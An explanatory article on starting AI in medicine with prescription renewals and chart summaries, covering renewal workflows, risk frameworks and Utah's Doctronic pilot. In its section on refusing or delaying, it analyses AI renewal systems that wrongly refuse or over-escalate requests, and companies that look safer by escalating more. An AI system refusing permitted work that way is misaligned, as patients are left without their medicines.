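# Low-stakes first uses of AI in clinical work: prescription renewals, chart summaries and the case for staged adoption

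## How prescriptions are renewed, and where AI comes in

Staged adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is a proposal to start AI systems on routine clinical work, such as renewing prescriptions or summarising patients' charts, before they diagnose illness or choose treatment. At every stage the system would pass doubtful cases to a physician, and its results would determine whether it moves on to harder tasks. The idea has supporters among clinicians, companies and regulators, and its main test so far is in Utah. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system, built by the company Doctronic, legally takes part in renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

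### One patient's renewal

A patient might take one tablet of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, every day. The original prescription gives a quantity, say 90 tablets, and a number of refills. Strictly, a refill is a further supply that the pharmacy may hand over under the existing prescription. Once the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) defines a renewal as a new order for a medicine the patient is already taking. In everyday speech and in many studies, "refill" can mean either one, and a "refill request" in a clinic's statistics is usually a request for a renewal.

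Many patients learn only at the pharmacy counter that they have run out of refills, David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, told Drug Topics for *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). A renewal request then has to reach the clinic. At the family practice in Hawaii that Prudencio and Kim describe, either the patient contacts the clinic directly or the pharmacy calls, sends an electronic message or faxes.

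There it joins an inbox queue, usually inside the electronic health record (EHR), which holds each patient's notes, test results, diagnoses and medicines. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified EHR in 2024. The same inbox receives test results, patients' questions and documents that need a signature. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages*, 295 primary care physicians received about 15 messages for every hour of clinic in 2023. Patients also write more than they used to. In a national study reported by AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, messages rose from 0.99 per active patient in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025.

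Eventually a clinician opens the request and decides whether the patient should stay on lisinopril at this dose. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that can raise potassium in the blood, so a recent blood test matters as well as a recent blood pressure reading. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* (Tokazewski, Peifer and Howell, 2022) divides such checks into temporal rules (has the patient had a visit and a blood test recently enough?) and metric rules (are the blood pressure and test results within range?).

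Until a few years ago, clinicians often had to look up the clinical information for a renewal themselves. At the Mayo Clinic, requests used to arrive with none attached. Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, describe a display that the clinic then added under each request for a blood-pressure medicine. It put green and red marks on blood pressures from the past 24 months and laboratory results from the past 12. Of 19,968 requests, 46% passed every check. Clinicians approved 90% of all requests, so they must have approved at least four in five of those that failed a check. Matulis and colleagues suspect that clinicians were short of time. But a red mark could simply mean that a reading was missing or old, and approving a request despite one was not necessarily a mistake, because going without the medicine also puts a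 patient at risk.

Physicians in Finland described the same dilemma in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021), a study based on observing five physicians as they renewed prescriptions and interviewing seven others in groups. These physicians could also consult a dispensing record, which shows what medicines pharmacies supplied and when but has no test results or notes, and an interaction database, which the software uses to warn about drugs that can do harm in combination. However, the dispensing record was hard to read, the clinic's own list of medicines was rarely up to date, and most of the warnings had little clinical importance. The physicians felt that with many requests and little time, renewing could turn from a therapeutic decision into a technical task. The sample was small, with twelve physicians from one municipality,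 but their complaint fits the Mayo figures.

If the clinician approves, the order goes to the pharmacy, nearly always electronically. *A Decade of Data Examined*, a US government review, reports that 92% of prescribers sent prescriptions this way in 2020. The pharmacist then separately checks the dose and the patient's other medicines, and contacts the prescriber if something looks wrong. Such contact seems to be uncommon. *The effect of electronic medical record system use on communication* (2015) counted 857 requests between pharmacists and prescribers. About 62% concerned refills, while 13 requests concerned an incorrect dose and one concerned an interaction. Nau told Drug Topics that pharmacists have an advantage over anyone working from a file, because the patient is there and the pharmacist can take a blood pressure.

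### The workload, and who carries it

Each renewal takes minutes, but a practice handles many of them. Citing earlier studies, Tokazewski and colleagues report that a primary care physician averages 10 to 25 requests a day and spends about 30 minutes on them. Penn Medicine, the health system where they work, handles about 11 million requests a year. A 2012 estimate from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) has fewer requests but more time spent on them, with each physician's patients generating 1,500 to 4,000 calls or faxes a year and up to 200 hours of work, or nearly five hours a week. The Utah Department of Commerce has said that renewals make up "roughly 80% of all medication activity", but it gave no source and did not define the activity.

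Some of this work is avoidable without new technology. A physician quoted by the American Medical Association reckons that prescribing for a whole year, instead of the usual 90 tablets and one refill, would halve the number of renewal requests.

Practices have mostly responded by delegating. A physician group agrees on a written protocol, and nurses, pharmacists or technicians apply it. At Penn Medicine, a protocol is a list of yes-or-no statements about the patient, and a request passes only if all of them are true. Tokazewski and colleagues report that 58% of all requests there were covered by a protocol and passed. A nurse may approve these with a physician's cosignature. Another 24% were covered by a protocol but failed. If a request fails because a visit or test is overdue, a nurse or medical assistant prepares the appointment or laboratory order before a physician looks at the request.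 If it fails because of an abnormal result, it goes straight to the physician. Physicians also handled the remaining 18%, which were for medicines without a Penn protocol.

Pharmacists can have more freedom under a collaborative practice agreement, a document in which physicians give them defined powers. *Pharmacist-Managed Refill Service Impacts on Clinician Workload and Medication Interventions* (Hurley-Kim, Keyvani and colleagues, 2023) examines this arrangement at a group of clinics for low-income patients. Patients had to be adults whom a clinician had seen within the past 12 months. Exclusions included controlled substances, painkillers and antibiotics. For everything else, the pharmacist compared the request with the patient's medication list, looked for overdue tests and visits, judged whether the drug and dose still suited the patient, and could then approve up to 180 days' supply.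 They handled about ten requests an hour.

A system's formulary, the list of medicines it may handle, can be long. AAACN's *Centralized Refill Renewals in a Large Healthcare System*, a presentation to an association of ambulatory care nurses, describes a central team with a protocol for about 800 medicines. Technicians may renew 460 of them. The team handles more than 50,000 requests a month, at an average of 2.8 minutes each. The claimed saving of 25,000 hours a month is hard to believe, because 50,000 requests at that speed take roughly 2,300 hours.

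Delegating renewals can save physicians work. At University Hospitals in Cleveland, pharmacists completed 3,750 diabetes requests in 2025 that never reached a physician or nurse practitioner, according to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Integration Into Refill Workflows Reduces Provider Burnout and Catches Safety Risks* (2026). Patients may also get an answer sooner. In *Implementation of a Multidisciplinary Medication Refill Protocol*, Khan, Kram and colleagues (2023) followed a Milwaukee clinic that sent every request to one dedicated nurse, who passed on only those that the protocol excluded or that raised concerns when she checked the chart. Among physicians in training, the median time to complete a request fell from 383 minutes to 79. Delegation may also make the checking more thorough. One physician interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*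 (2024) valued the nurse practitioners who took over renewals because they noticed when a patient had not had a visit for a year and a half. These are mostly measures of speed and effort, and Tokazewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established how protocols affect patients' health.

### Fixed rules and language models

A protocol made of yes-or-no statements is easy to turn into software, and companies did so years before the current wave of AI. The California Health Care Foundation's *Putting Refill Automation Tech to the Test in the Safety Net* (2019) called renewal "an ideal task for automation because it consists of repeatable steps". Northern Light Health's *Healthfinch Embedded Refills* (2023) explains one such product to the health system's staff. The EHR sends the request and the patient's data to the software, which applies the criteria for that medicine and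 returns a recommended action. Health Catalyst's *Embedded Refills* advertises more than 50 checks and presents the absence of "probabilistic AI" as a selling point.

The probabilistic kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. It is first trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training enables it to answer questions, hold a conversation and pick facts out of a doctor's free-text note, without a programmer writing the rules for doing so. Fixed-rule software gives the same answer to the same data every time, and anyone can look up which condition failed, but it can't use a sentence such as "stopped the tablets in March because of a cough" unless somebody has first entered the fact in the right box. A language model can read that sentence, but it may word its answer differently on another day, and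 it sometimes produces a fluent statement with no basis in the record, an error known as hallucination.

*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), a clinical review, cites evaluations in which language models identified clinical findings in notes with at least 90% accuracy and extracted data from artificial patient records with over 98% accuracy. It also warns that models are most likely to invent information when the record is sparse. For any summary that could change an allergy entry, it recommends tying the model's output to passages in the source record and having a clinician sign it off.

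Language models and fixed rules are worth combining in one product because they are good at different things. The model can question the patient and read the notes, while the rules enforce the formulary, the acceptable range for a test result and the interaction warnings. Because the rules are fixed, a patient cannot get a medicine added to the formulary by arguing for it. The weak point is that the rules rely on information from the model. If the model reads 40 mg as 10 mg, the rules will check the wrong dose and approve it.

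### From drafting to deciding

People now use AI to renew prescriptions, but this was not among the seven most common uses in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In that survey, 72% of US physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research (39%), followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), and billing codes and visit notes (28%). Chart summaries, which are short accounts of a patient's record for a clinician to work from, were also at 28%, up from 12% in 2024. Fewer physicians used AI to draft replies to patients (19%) or help with diagnosis (17%).

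Even the clerical uses have had mixed results. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the visit note, reduced documentation time at five academic medical centres in a JAMA study summarised by 2 Minute Medicine's *2MM AI Roundup*. Clinicians who used them fitted in about half an extra visit per week. Message drafts did less well in a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices, reported by Patient Care Online (2026). The drafts often missed clinical context, and physicians had to edit them.

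Visit notes, message drafts and chart summaries all leave the decision with a clinician. A renewal is itself a decision, though one that continues a treatment somebody has already chosen, whereas diagnosis and the choice of a new treatment have no earlier decision to lean on. How much authority the system has is a separate question from which task it performs, and the lisinopril request could go through with the AI in any of three roles:

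- **Drafting for a clinician.** The system gathers the past year's blood pressures and test results into a summary, and the clinician decides.
- **Deciding with a clinician's approval.** The system concludes that the renewal should go ahead, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician has agreed. This check is a pre-release review.
- **Deciding alone.** The system sends the order to the pharmacy without a clinician approving that case first, which makes it an autonomous renewal. A clinician may still look at the case afterwards, in a retrospective review of every decision or of a sample.

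Clinician approval and AI autonomy are sharply distinct on paper, but the difference in practice depends on how closely the clinician looks. Ordinary renewals already go through quickly. One doctor in *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* (2025) said that "a physician can authorize five medications with one click", provided staff have queued them up properly. Utah's agreement with Doctronic uses both arrangements in turn. Drug Topics reported that a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the order goes out. In later phases, according to Nau, the AI will decide independently, while a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber.

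## What makes a clinical task low in stakes

The plan to start AI on renewals and chart summaries assumes that these tasks are low in stakes. "Stakes" can refer to any of five properties, and a task may do well on some of them and badly on others:

- how bad an error can be
- how often errors occur
- whether someone downstream will notice an error
- whether anyone can undo the harm in time
- how many patients one fault reaches

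A statement's potential for harm is separate from whether it is true. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades risky statements by AI systems from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening if someone acts on it without supervision). The grade depends only on what could happen if someone acted on the statement, so even a correct one can score high. In a chart summary, a misplaced decimal point in a dose could be fatal, while the wrong year for an appendix operation would rarely matter.

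Dangerous errors can also be concentrated in certain questions, which an average error rate does not show. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) gave 34 models a set of clinical questions and counted how many models chose a high-risk answer to each. Without reference material, models repeatedly chose high-risk answers to some of the questions. Giving them clean evidence greatly reduced this. If different models tend to fail on the same questions, using one model to check another will catch fewer dangerous errors than their separate error rates suggest.

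Whether someone notices an error depends on the error as well as on the person checking. A pharmacist will probably question a renewal at ten times the usual dose, but a renewal for a patient whose blood test is a year overdue looks like any other. The stakes also depend on how much time there is to correct the error. A slightly wrong dose of a daily tablet may take months to do damage, and a clinician can correct it at the next visit, but a wrong decision about a stroke can cause irreversible harm within hours.

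Software differs most from people in how many patients one fault can reach. A tired nurse makes mistakes on one shift in one clinic, while a wrong rule in a renewal program affects every patient who meets its conditions until someone corrects it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, pointed out in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) that copies of a program can spread widely, often outside the manufacturer's control.

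### Expected harm

Most of this fits into one formula:

expected harm = number of cases × chance of error × chance it goes uncaught × average harm

The average harm here covers only the errors that nobody catches. These are milder than errors in general if checkers mostly catch gross mistakes, and worse if checkers mostly catch misspelt names. Average harm also depends on reversibility, because a wrong dose corrected after a week usually does less harm than one that continues for a year.

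The following example is invented, and its figures are not estimates for any real system.

| | Renewals | Diagnostic uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 0.5%, or 5,000 | 5%, or 500 |
| Wrong decisions that cause harm | 2%, or 100 | 20%, or 100 |
| People injured | 100 | 100 |
| Injuries per case | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The share of wrong decisions that cause harm depends on how often errors go uncaught and how often uncaught errors injure someone. For renewals, a 2% share could mean that a fifth of errors go uncaught and a tenth of those injure someone. The example also counts every injury as equally bad, which understates the relative risk of diagnosis if a missed cancer is typically worse than a poorly chosen dose.

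In this example, a single renewal is a hundred times safer than a single diagnostic use, yet both programmes injure the same number of people, so low stakes per case do not guarantee low stakes in total. A million renewals is a realistic number, since Penn Medicine alone handles about 11 million requests a year.

A renewal program could still reduce injuries, because clinicians get some renewals wrong too. Its results should be compared with the injuries that would have happened without the AI. If clinicians made the wrong decision in 0.6% of the same million cases, and the same share of their errors caused harm, they would injure 120 people, and the program would prevent 20 injuries. The total matters because it determines how much checking is worthwhile. A physician reviewing a few hundred cases couldn't detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, but that difference affects a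 thousand decisions in a million.

The formula gives an average, which can hide the risk of a fault that reaches many patients at once. If the 5,000 errors in the example are unrelated to each other, roughly 100 people are injured in most years. Suppose instead that the program makes no errors in a normal year, but has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a fault that makes every renewal wrong. Expected harm is still 100 injuries a year, but that is now the average of 199 years with none and one year with 20,000. A trial lasting a few months would very probably find nothing wrong.

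### Easy, frequent or administrative tasks

Prescription renewals are frequent, partly clerical and mostly covered by written protocols. A dangerous task can also have any of these features, so they don't prove that renewals are low in stakes.

Copying a child's weight into a chart is easy, but many children's doses depend on weight, and recording pounds as kilograms more than doubles them. Giving insulin is one of the most common tasks on many hospital wards, but an overdose can kill. Sending a referral is administrative, but losing one for suspected cancer delays the patient's diagnosis.

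A task can have an exact rule for the right answer and still be risky. For example, software can calculate a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and planned exercise. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists such a calculator among the software that the agency regulates as a medical device. One reason is that the patient has to act on the answer quickly.

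A task that is easy to check can still be high in stakes, because someone has to do the check. Confirming which knee to operate on takes a moment, but skipping that step can lead to surgery on the wrong leg. Conversely, some low-stakes work is hard to check. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorts uses of AI "judges", which are models that grade other models' output, into three tiers of clinical risk. Summarising research literature is in the lowest tier because errors have no direct effect on patients, but checking a summary properly can require reading the papers.

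These features are still good reasons to choose a task for early use of AI, because they make it easier to learn how well a system works. A frequent task produces evidence quickly, and a well-specified one has right answers to score the system against. But neither feature means that the system's mistakes will do little harm.

### How regulators grade risk

The IMDRF's 2014 framework grades medical software from Category I, the lowest impact, to Category IV, the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the clinical decision. Output that "informs" gives a clinician options or gathers relevant information, without triggering immediate or near-term action. Output that "drives" care helps guide the next test or treatment. Output that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action.

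The categories in the table are the IMDRF's. The placement of the tasks is an application of its definitions.

| Task | Weight of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | Informs | I | I | II |
| Advice to a clinician on a renewal, diagnosis or treatment | Drives | I | II | III |
| Autonomous renewal, diagnosis or treatment | Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

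The IMDRF uses "non-serious" for conditions that progress slowly and predictably, can be managed effectively and need only minor interventions. Stable high blood pressure seems to fit, although it can eventually cause a stroke. If so, an AI system that renews lisinopril by itself would be in Category II, and one that only summarises the blood pressure record would be in Category I. Among the IMDRF's own examples, software that stores past blood pressures for a clinician to review is in Category I, an insulin calculator is in Category II, and software that reads brain scans to guide treatment of an acute stroke is in Category IV.

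Two further rules can raise a renewal system's category. Software for several conditions takes the category of the most serious one, so adding one medicine for a critical condition to the formulary could move an autonomous system from Category II to Category IV. And if patients use the software for a serious condition without professional support, the framework treats that condition as critical. Renewal systems can therefore fall into different categories. The framework also doesn't account for the fact that a renewal continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen, which is the main reason for thinking renewals safer than diagnosis.

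The framework also leaves out much of the expected-harm formula. The IMDRF acknowledges that users' ability to detect errors affects safety, but neither this ability, the error rate nor the number of cases determines the category. IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) describes risk in the usual engineering way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It adds that experts disagree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting that probability to 1 and, where possible, estimating the other factors that affect risk.

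In the invented example, this means assuming that every decision is wrong and asking how often a wrong decision causes harm, which is 2% of the time for renewals and 20% for diagnosis. Renewals are still less risky, by a factor of ten instead of a hundred, and the result no longer depends on the company's claims about accuracy. The IMDRF also advises assigning the category before considering safeguards, so a company couldn't move its product into a lower category just by adding a check, even a useful one.

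US law draws a line where the IMDRF has a scale. Since 2016 it has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA explains its reading of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised in January. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
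2. It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but since the revision the FDA says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that manufacturers may struggle to show that only one option is appropriate. Urgency can also disqualify a product. Faruq and Deoras explain that the new policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a clinician to consider, but not one that predicts the risk over the next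 24 hours, because the clinician may not have time to review its reasoning.

The IMDRF table mainly captures how bad the consequences could be, while the FDA's fourth condition addresses the chance that an error goes uncaught. But the condition covers only whether professionals are able to check, and those who can check may not do so. Chart summaries benefit from this approach because, according to Hardian Health, the guidance treats patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, as outside device regulation. An autonomous renewal does not fit the exclusion because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. Whether a renewal system needs FDA approval is a separate legal question, which has come up in Utah.

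In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with a grid that resembles the IMDRF's. One axis is whether the software gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, relates the first axis to the probability of harm, because an error is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight, and the second to its severity.

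An autonomous renewal would be at the far end of the activity axis, but its consequences depend on the medicine. MedTech Dive reports a similar contrast from the paper between a device that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself and one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Information can also be risky. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high even though the software takes no action.

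The discussion paper is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which functions count as devices or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### The harm of refusing or delaying

A renewal system can also do harm by refusing a request it should have approved, or by sending it to a physician who doesn't get to it before the patient's tablets run out. Treatment then stops, and the patient may be worse off than if the system had renewed the prescription based on an old blood test.

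Regulators recognise this kind of harm. The IMDRF lists delayed and absent information among the hazards of software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper raises safety concerns about both escalating too much and escalating too little. A system that refused every request would never approve a dangerous one, but it would be useless and often harmful.

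The formula therefore needs to be applied twice, to wrongful approvals and to wrongful refusals and delays, and the results added. Suppose the company in the invented example makes its renewal program stricter. Wrongful approvals fall by half, from 5,000 to 2,500, which prevents 50 injuries. But the program also wrongly delays another 30,000 requests, and 0.2% of those patients are injured while they are without their medicine. That adds 60 injuries, so the stricter program causes 10 more injuries than it prevents. It would be safer only if the delays injured fewer than one in 600 of the affected patients.

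Patients are more likely to notice a refusal than a wrongful approval, because a refusal leaves them without their tablets. Noticing helps only if they can quickly reach someone who can approve the request. A patient whose case is escalated may lose nothing if the answer comes the same day, but a week's wait can amount to a refusal. The stakes of a renewal system therefore depend partly on how many clinicians are available to handle the cases it doesn't complete.

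A company that reports only wrongful approvals can make its system look safer by escalating more requests. To detect this, a regulator would also need to know how many requests the system refused or escalated, how long those patients waited, and how many ran out of medicine.

### A hard case: the missing allergy

Suppose a patient once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, and the only record of it is a sentence in an old hospital letter. Before the patient's visit for a sinus infection, an AI system summarises the chart and leaves out the allergy. The physician reads the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

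The danger comes from the allergy and doesn't depend on how serious the sinus infection is, but the regulatory categories suggest little cause for concern. The summary only informs the physician and a sinus infection is usually minor, which points to Category I. If the manufacturer also offers the software for critical conditions, it moves up only to Category II. According to Hardian Health, the FDA's guidance treats patient summaries as outside device regulation.

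This case looks more worrying when assessed on the five properties. The error could kill the patient. It may be rare, but a fault that makes the software skip scanned letters would affect every patient whose allergy is recorded only in such a letter. The prescription is easy to cancel before the patient takes the tablet, but a severe reaction can begin within minutes afterwards.

The stakes depend mostly on whether someone notices an omission. If a summary wrongly lists an allergy, the physician can look for the source or ask the patient. If it leaves an allergy out, the physician sees nothing to question. Faruq and Deoras include such cases in their definition of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system: people may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The IMDRF describes a similar weakness in a hypothetical program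 that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. Clinicians review only the patients it flags, so they don't find out about those it misses.

Other safeguards might still catch the error because they don't rely on the summary. The physician or the pharmacist could ask about allergies, and the patient might recognise the drug's name. Prescribing software could raise an alert, but only if someone had entered the allergy in the proper field. But if the physician pastes the summary into a referral letter, the specialist who receives it may miss the allergy too.

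An allergy omitted from a summary is unlikely to cause harm if physicians always check allergies before prescribing, as they should with or without AI. But a summary saves time by letting them read less of the chart, so they may check less often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that physicians using a new summary tool miss 5% of the allergies it omits because they still check for themselves. If they trust the tool a year later and miss 40%, expected harm is eight times as high, although the software makes no more errors than before.

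Summarising a chart is therefore low in stakes only in some settings. In a clinic where staff ask every patient about allergies before prescribing, they will usually catch an allergy missing from the summary in time. If they have stopped asking because the summary normally includes allergies, the same omission can lead to a patient's death.

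## Is renewing a prescription a routine task?

Supporters and critics of AI renewals disagree about what a renewal is. Supporters see it as continuing a decision that a clinician has already made. In their view, the patient has a diagnosis and has taken the medicine before, so the only remaining step is to confirm that nothing important has changed, and fixed rules can settle most requests. Doctronic argues this in its proposal to the state, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). The company writes that requests for chronic medicines "follow a routine pattern", and that clinicians often approve them without contacting the patient or by working through a standard set of questions. It concludes that renewals carry lower risk and can be regulated more lightly. The office's public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,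 similarly describes renewals as "administrative work that often slows down clinics".

The other view is that every renewal is a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, took this view in a letter of 20 April asking for the pilot's suspension. The 11 members who signed it wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". They warned that unless someone adjusts the dose safely, looks for side effects and new interactions, and makes sure that the medicine still works, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar argument in June, adding that a renewal request sometimes lets a clinician discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

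The board is right that approving a renewal unchanged means deciding that no change is needed. Doctronic's system is not allowed to change a dose, but it still has to detect when a dose has become wrong so that it can escalate the case. The state accepts this. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent a day after the board's letter, officials replied that the AI must screen for new side effects, analyse interactions, confirm allergies and evaluate whether the medicine is still effective, which is close to the board's own list. The two sides mostly agree on what to check before a renewal, but disagree on whether software can check it with the information it has.

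The Finnish physicians interviewed by Oravainen and colleagues took a position between these two. They considered some medicines, such as melatonin, antihistamines and paracetamol, "easy" renewals that needed little monitoring. But their decisions also depended on the patient. They were willing to renew even warfarin, a blood thinner that requires frequent tests, without asking for a special check-up if the patient already had regular follow-up. If they didn't know the patient, they hesitated over medicines they would otherwise have renewed.

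These physicians also felt that a full review of a patient's medicines belonged in an appointment, because they had too little information when renewing a prescription. If they are right, the board expects too much of the renewal itself. But quick renewals are then safe only if the appointments take place, so somebody has to check that they do.

### What needs checking, and where the answers are

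A patient who uses Doctronic first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national network that supplies dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case. Otherwise the AI questions the patient on eight points from the company's proposal, which the table lists. The table's other columns are inferred from what each source usually contains.

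| Check | Patient's replies | Dispensing record | What the EHR can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, dose and frequency | The label, and how the patient really takes it | The latest prescription supplied | A recent decision to stop or change it |
| Reason for taking it | Yes, if the patient knows | No | The recorded diagnosis |
| Whether it works | Yes, for pain and other symptoms | No | Past blood pressures, blood sugar and cholesterol |
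| Side effects | Those the patient can feel | A hint, if the patient stopped collecting it | Kidney, liver and potassium problems |
| Interactions | Supplements and medicines bought without a prescription | Other prescriptions | Changes made during a hospital stay |
| New illnesses and overdue tests | Whatever the patient remembers | No | Diagnoses, discharge letters and test results |
| Allergies | Reactions the patient remembers | A hint at most | Reactions the patient has forgotten |
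| Related symptoms | Yes | No | Findings from an examination |

No single source covers everything. A clinician who reads only the EHR may not find out that the patient takes ibuprofen from a supermarket or stopped the tablets a month ago. Asking the patient can help with both, and the dispensing record shows whether the patient has been collecting the medicine on time. A chatbot that can ask as many questions as needed could plausibly question the patient better than a physician who never contacts them.

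Laboratory tests are the biggest gap. Doctronic's proposal treats "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests" as part of the medical history, which the AI gathers by talking to the patient. Patients may remember having a blood test, but few know their potassium level. A patient on lisinopril may feel well, collect every supply on time and report no side effects even though the medicine has raised their potassium to a dangerous level. Only a blood test would reveal this, because the patient would pass every check based on conversation and dispensing data.

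Some facts are easier to get from the patient than from the clinic's record. At the Mayo Clinic, Matulis and colleagues used rules that checked for a positive pregnancy test in the past 12 months in patients of childbearing age, because several blood-pressure medicines can harm a fetus. A test taken at home may not be in the record, but the patient could report it.

### The state's memorandum on patient records

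Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without access to the patient's EHR. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, which considers whether the pilot should require that access.

The office calls the EHR "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts dispensing data "a fill record". It points out that the EHR adds test results, past blood pressures and diagnoses that a patient may not volunteer. For example, a patient taking a common type of antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make that medicine unsuitable. A hospital letter may show that a specialist stopped a medicine whose prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. The EHR may also record an allergic reaction to a single dose, or a physician's suspicion that the patient is passing the tablets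 on to someone else.

The memorandum then compares Doctronic with the way Americans already get prescriptions:

- **Emergency departments and urgent care.** Clinicians often have no previous relationship with the patient, and may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient tells them.
- **Telehealth companies.** Their clinicians have for years renewed chronic medicines for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see.
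- **Pharmacists.** Most states let them supply a non-controlled medicine without authorisation if they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency supply of 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, to a patient whose medicine is on file at the pharmacy.
- **Primary care.** A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, although the office concedes that national data on the depth of review are limited.

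From these examples, the office concludes that compulsory EHR access would hold Doctronic to a standard that several conventional services don't meet.

The office then largely undercuts the comparison, acknowledging that it "is not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". In an emergency department, the clinician examines the patient, takes vital signs and often prescribes only a short course. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person. A text exchange replaces none of this. The office also acknowledges that past records matter most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers, because the decision depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed over time.

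The pharmacists' emergency supply is an especially weak precedent. It is meant to last only until someone can reach the prescriber, who remains responsible for the treatment. A patient could renew through Doctronic several times without going back to the prescriber before the programme's limit requires a visit.

The office considered three options:

- **Option A, a hard requirement.** Doctronic could renew only if it retrieved the patient's EHR from another provider, or if the patient agreed on the first or second visit to the platform to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a record.
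- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would have to recommend these steps, but patients could decline both and still get a renewal. The company would record their reasons.
- **Option C, no change.** The pilot would continue under its existing terms.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose Option B. Its main objection to Option A is that it would shut out patients who have no usual doctor. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. The objection overstates the obstacle, because patients without a doctor could still take the free appointment. Option A would exclude only those whose records Doctronic couldn't retrieve and who also refused the appointment, and the office has no estimate of that number. Option A is also weaker than it sounds, because a record that starts with a video call contains little more than what the patient said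 unless the clinician orders tests.

One of the office's three reasons for thinking Option B is safe enough is that its information is comparable with that of conventional services, but this is hard to reconcile with the office's own admission about chronic care. Another is that the pilot will produce valuable data on the safety of AI renewals and on why patients don't connect their records. This is a reason to run a study, but it doesn't make any patient in the study safer.

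The remaining reason is that Option A would add little protection. The office points out that a physician currently reviews every renewal before it goes out, but that protection ends when the pilot enters its later phases. It also argues that the formulary already excludes the medicines for which an EHR matters most, including "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". If that were true, the lack of test results would matter much less.

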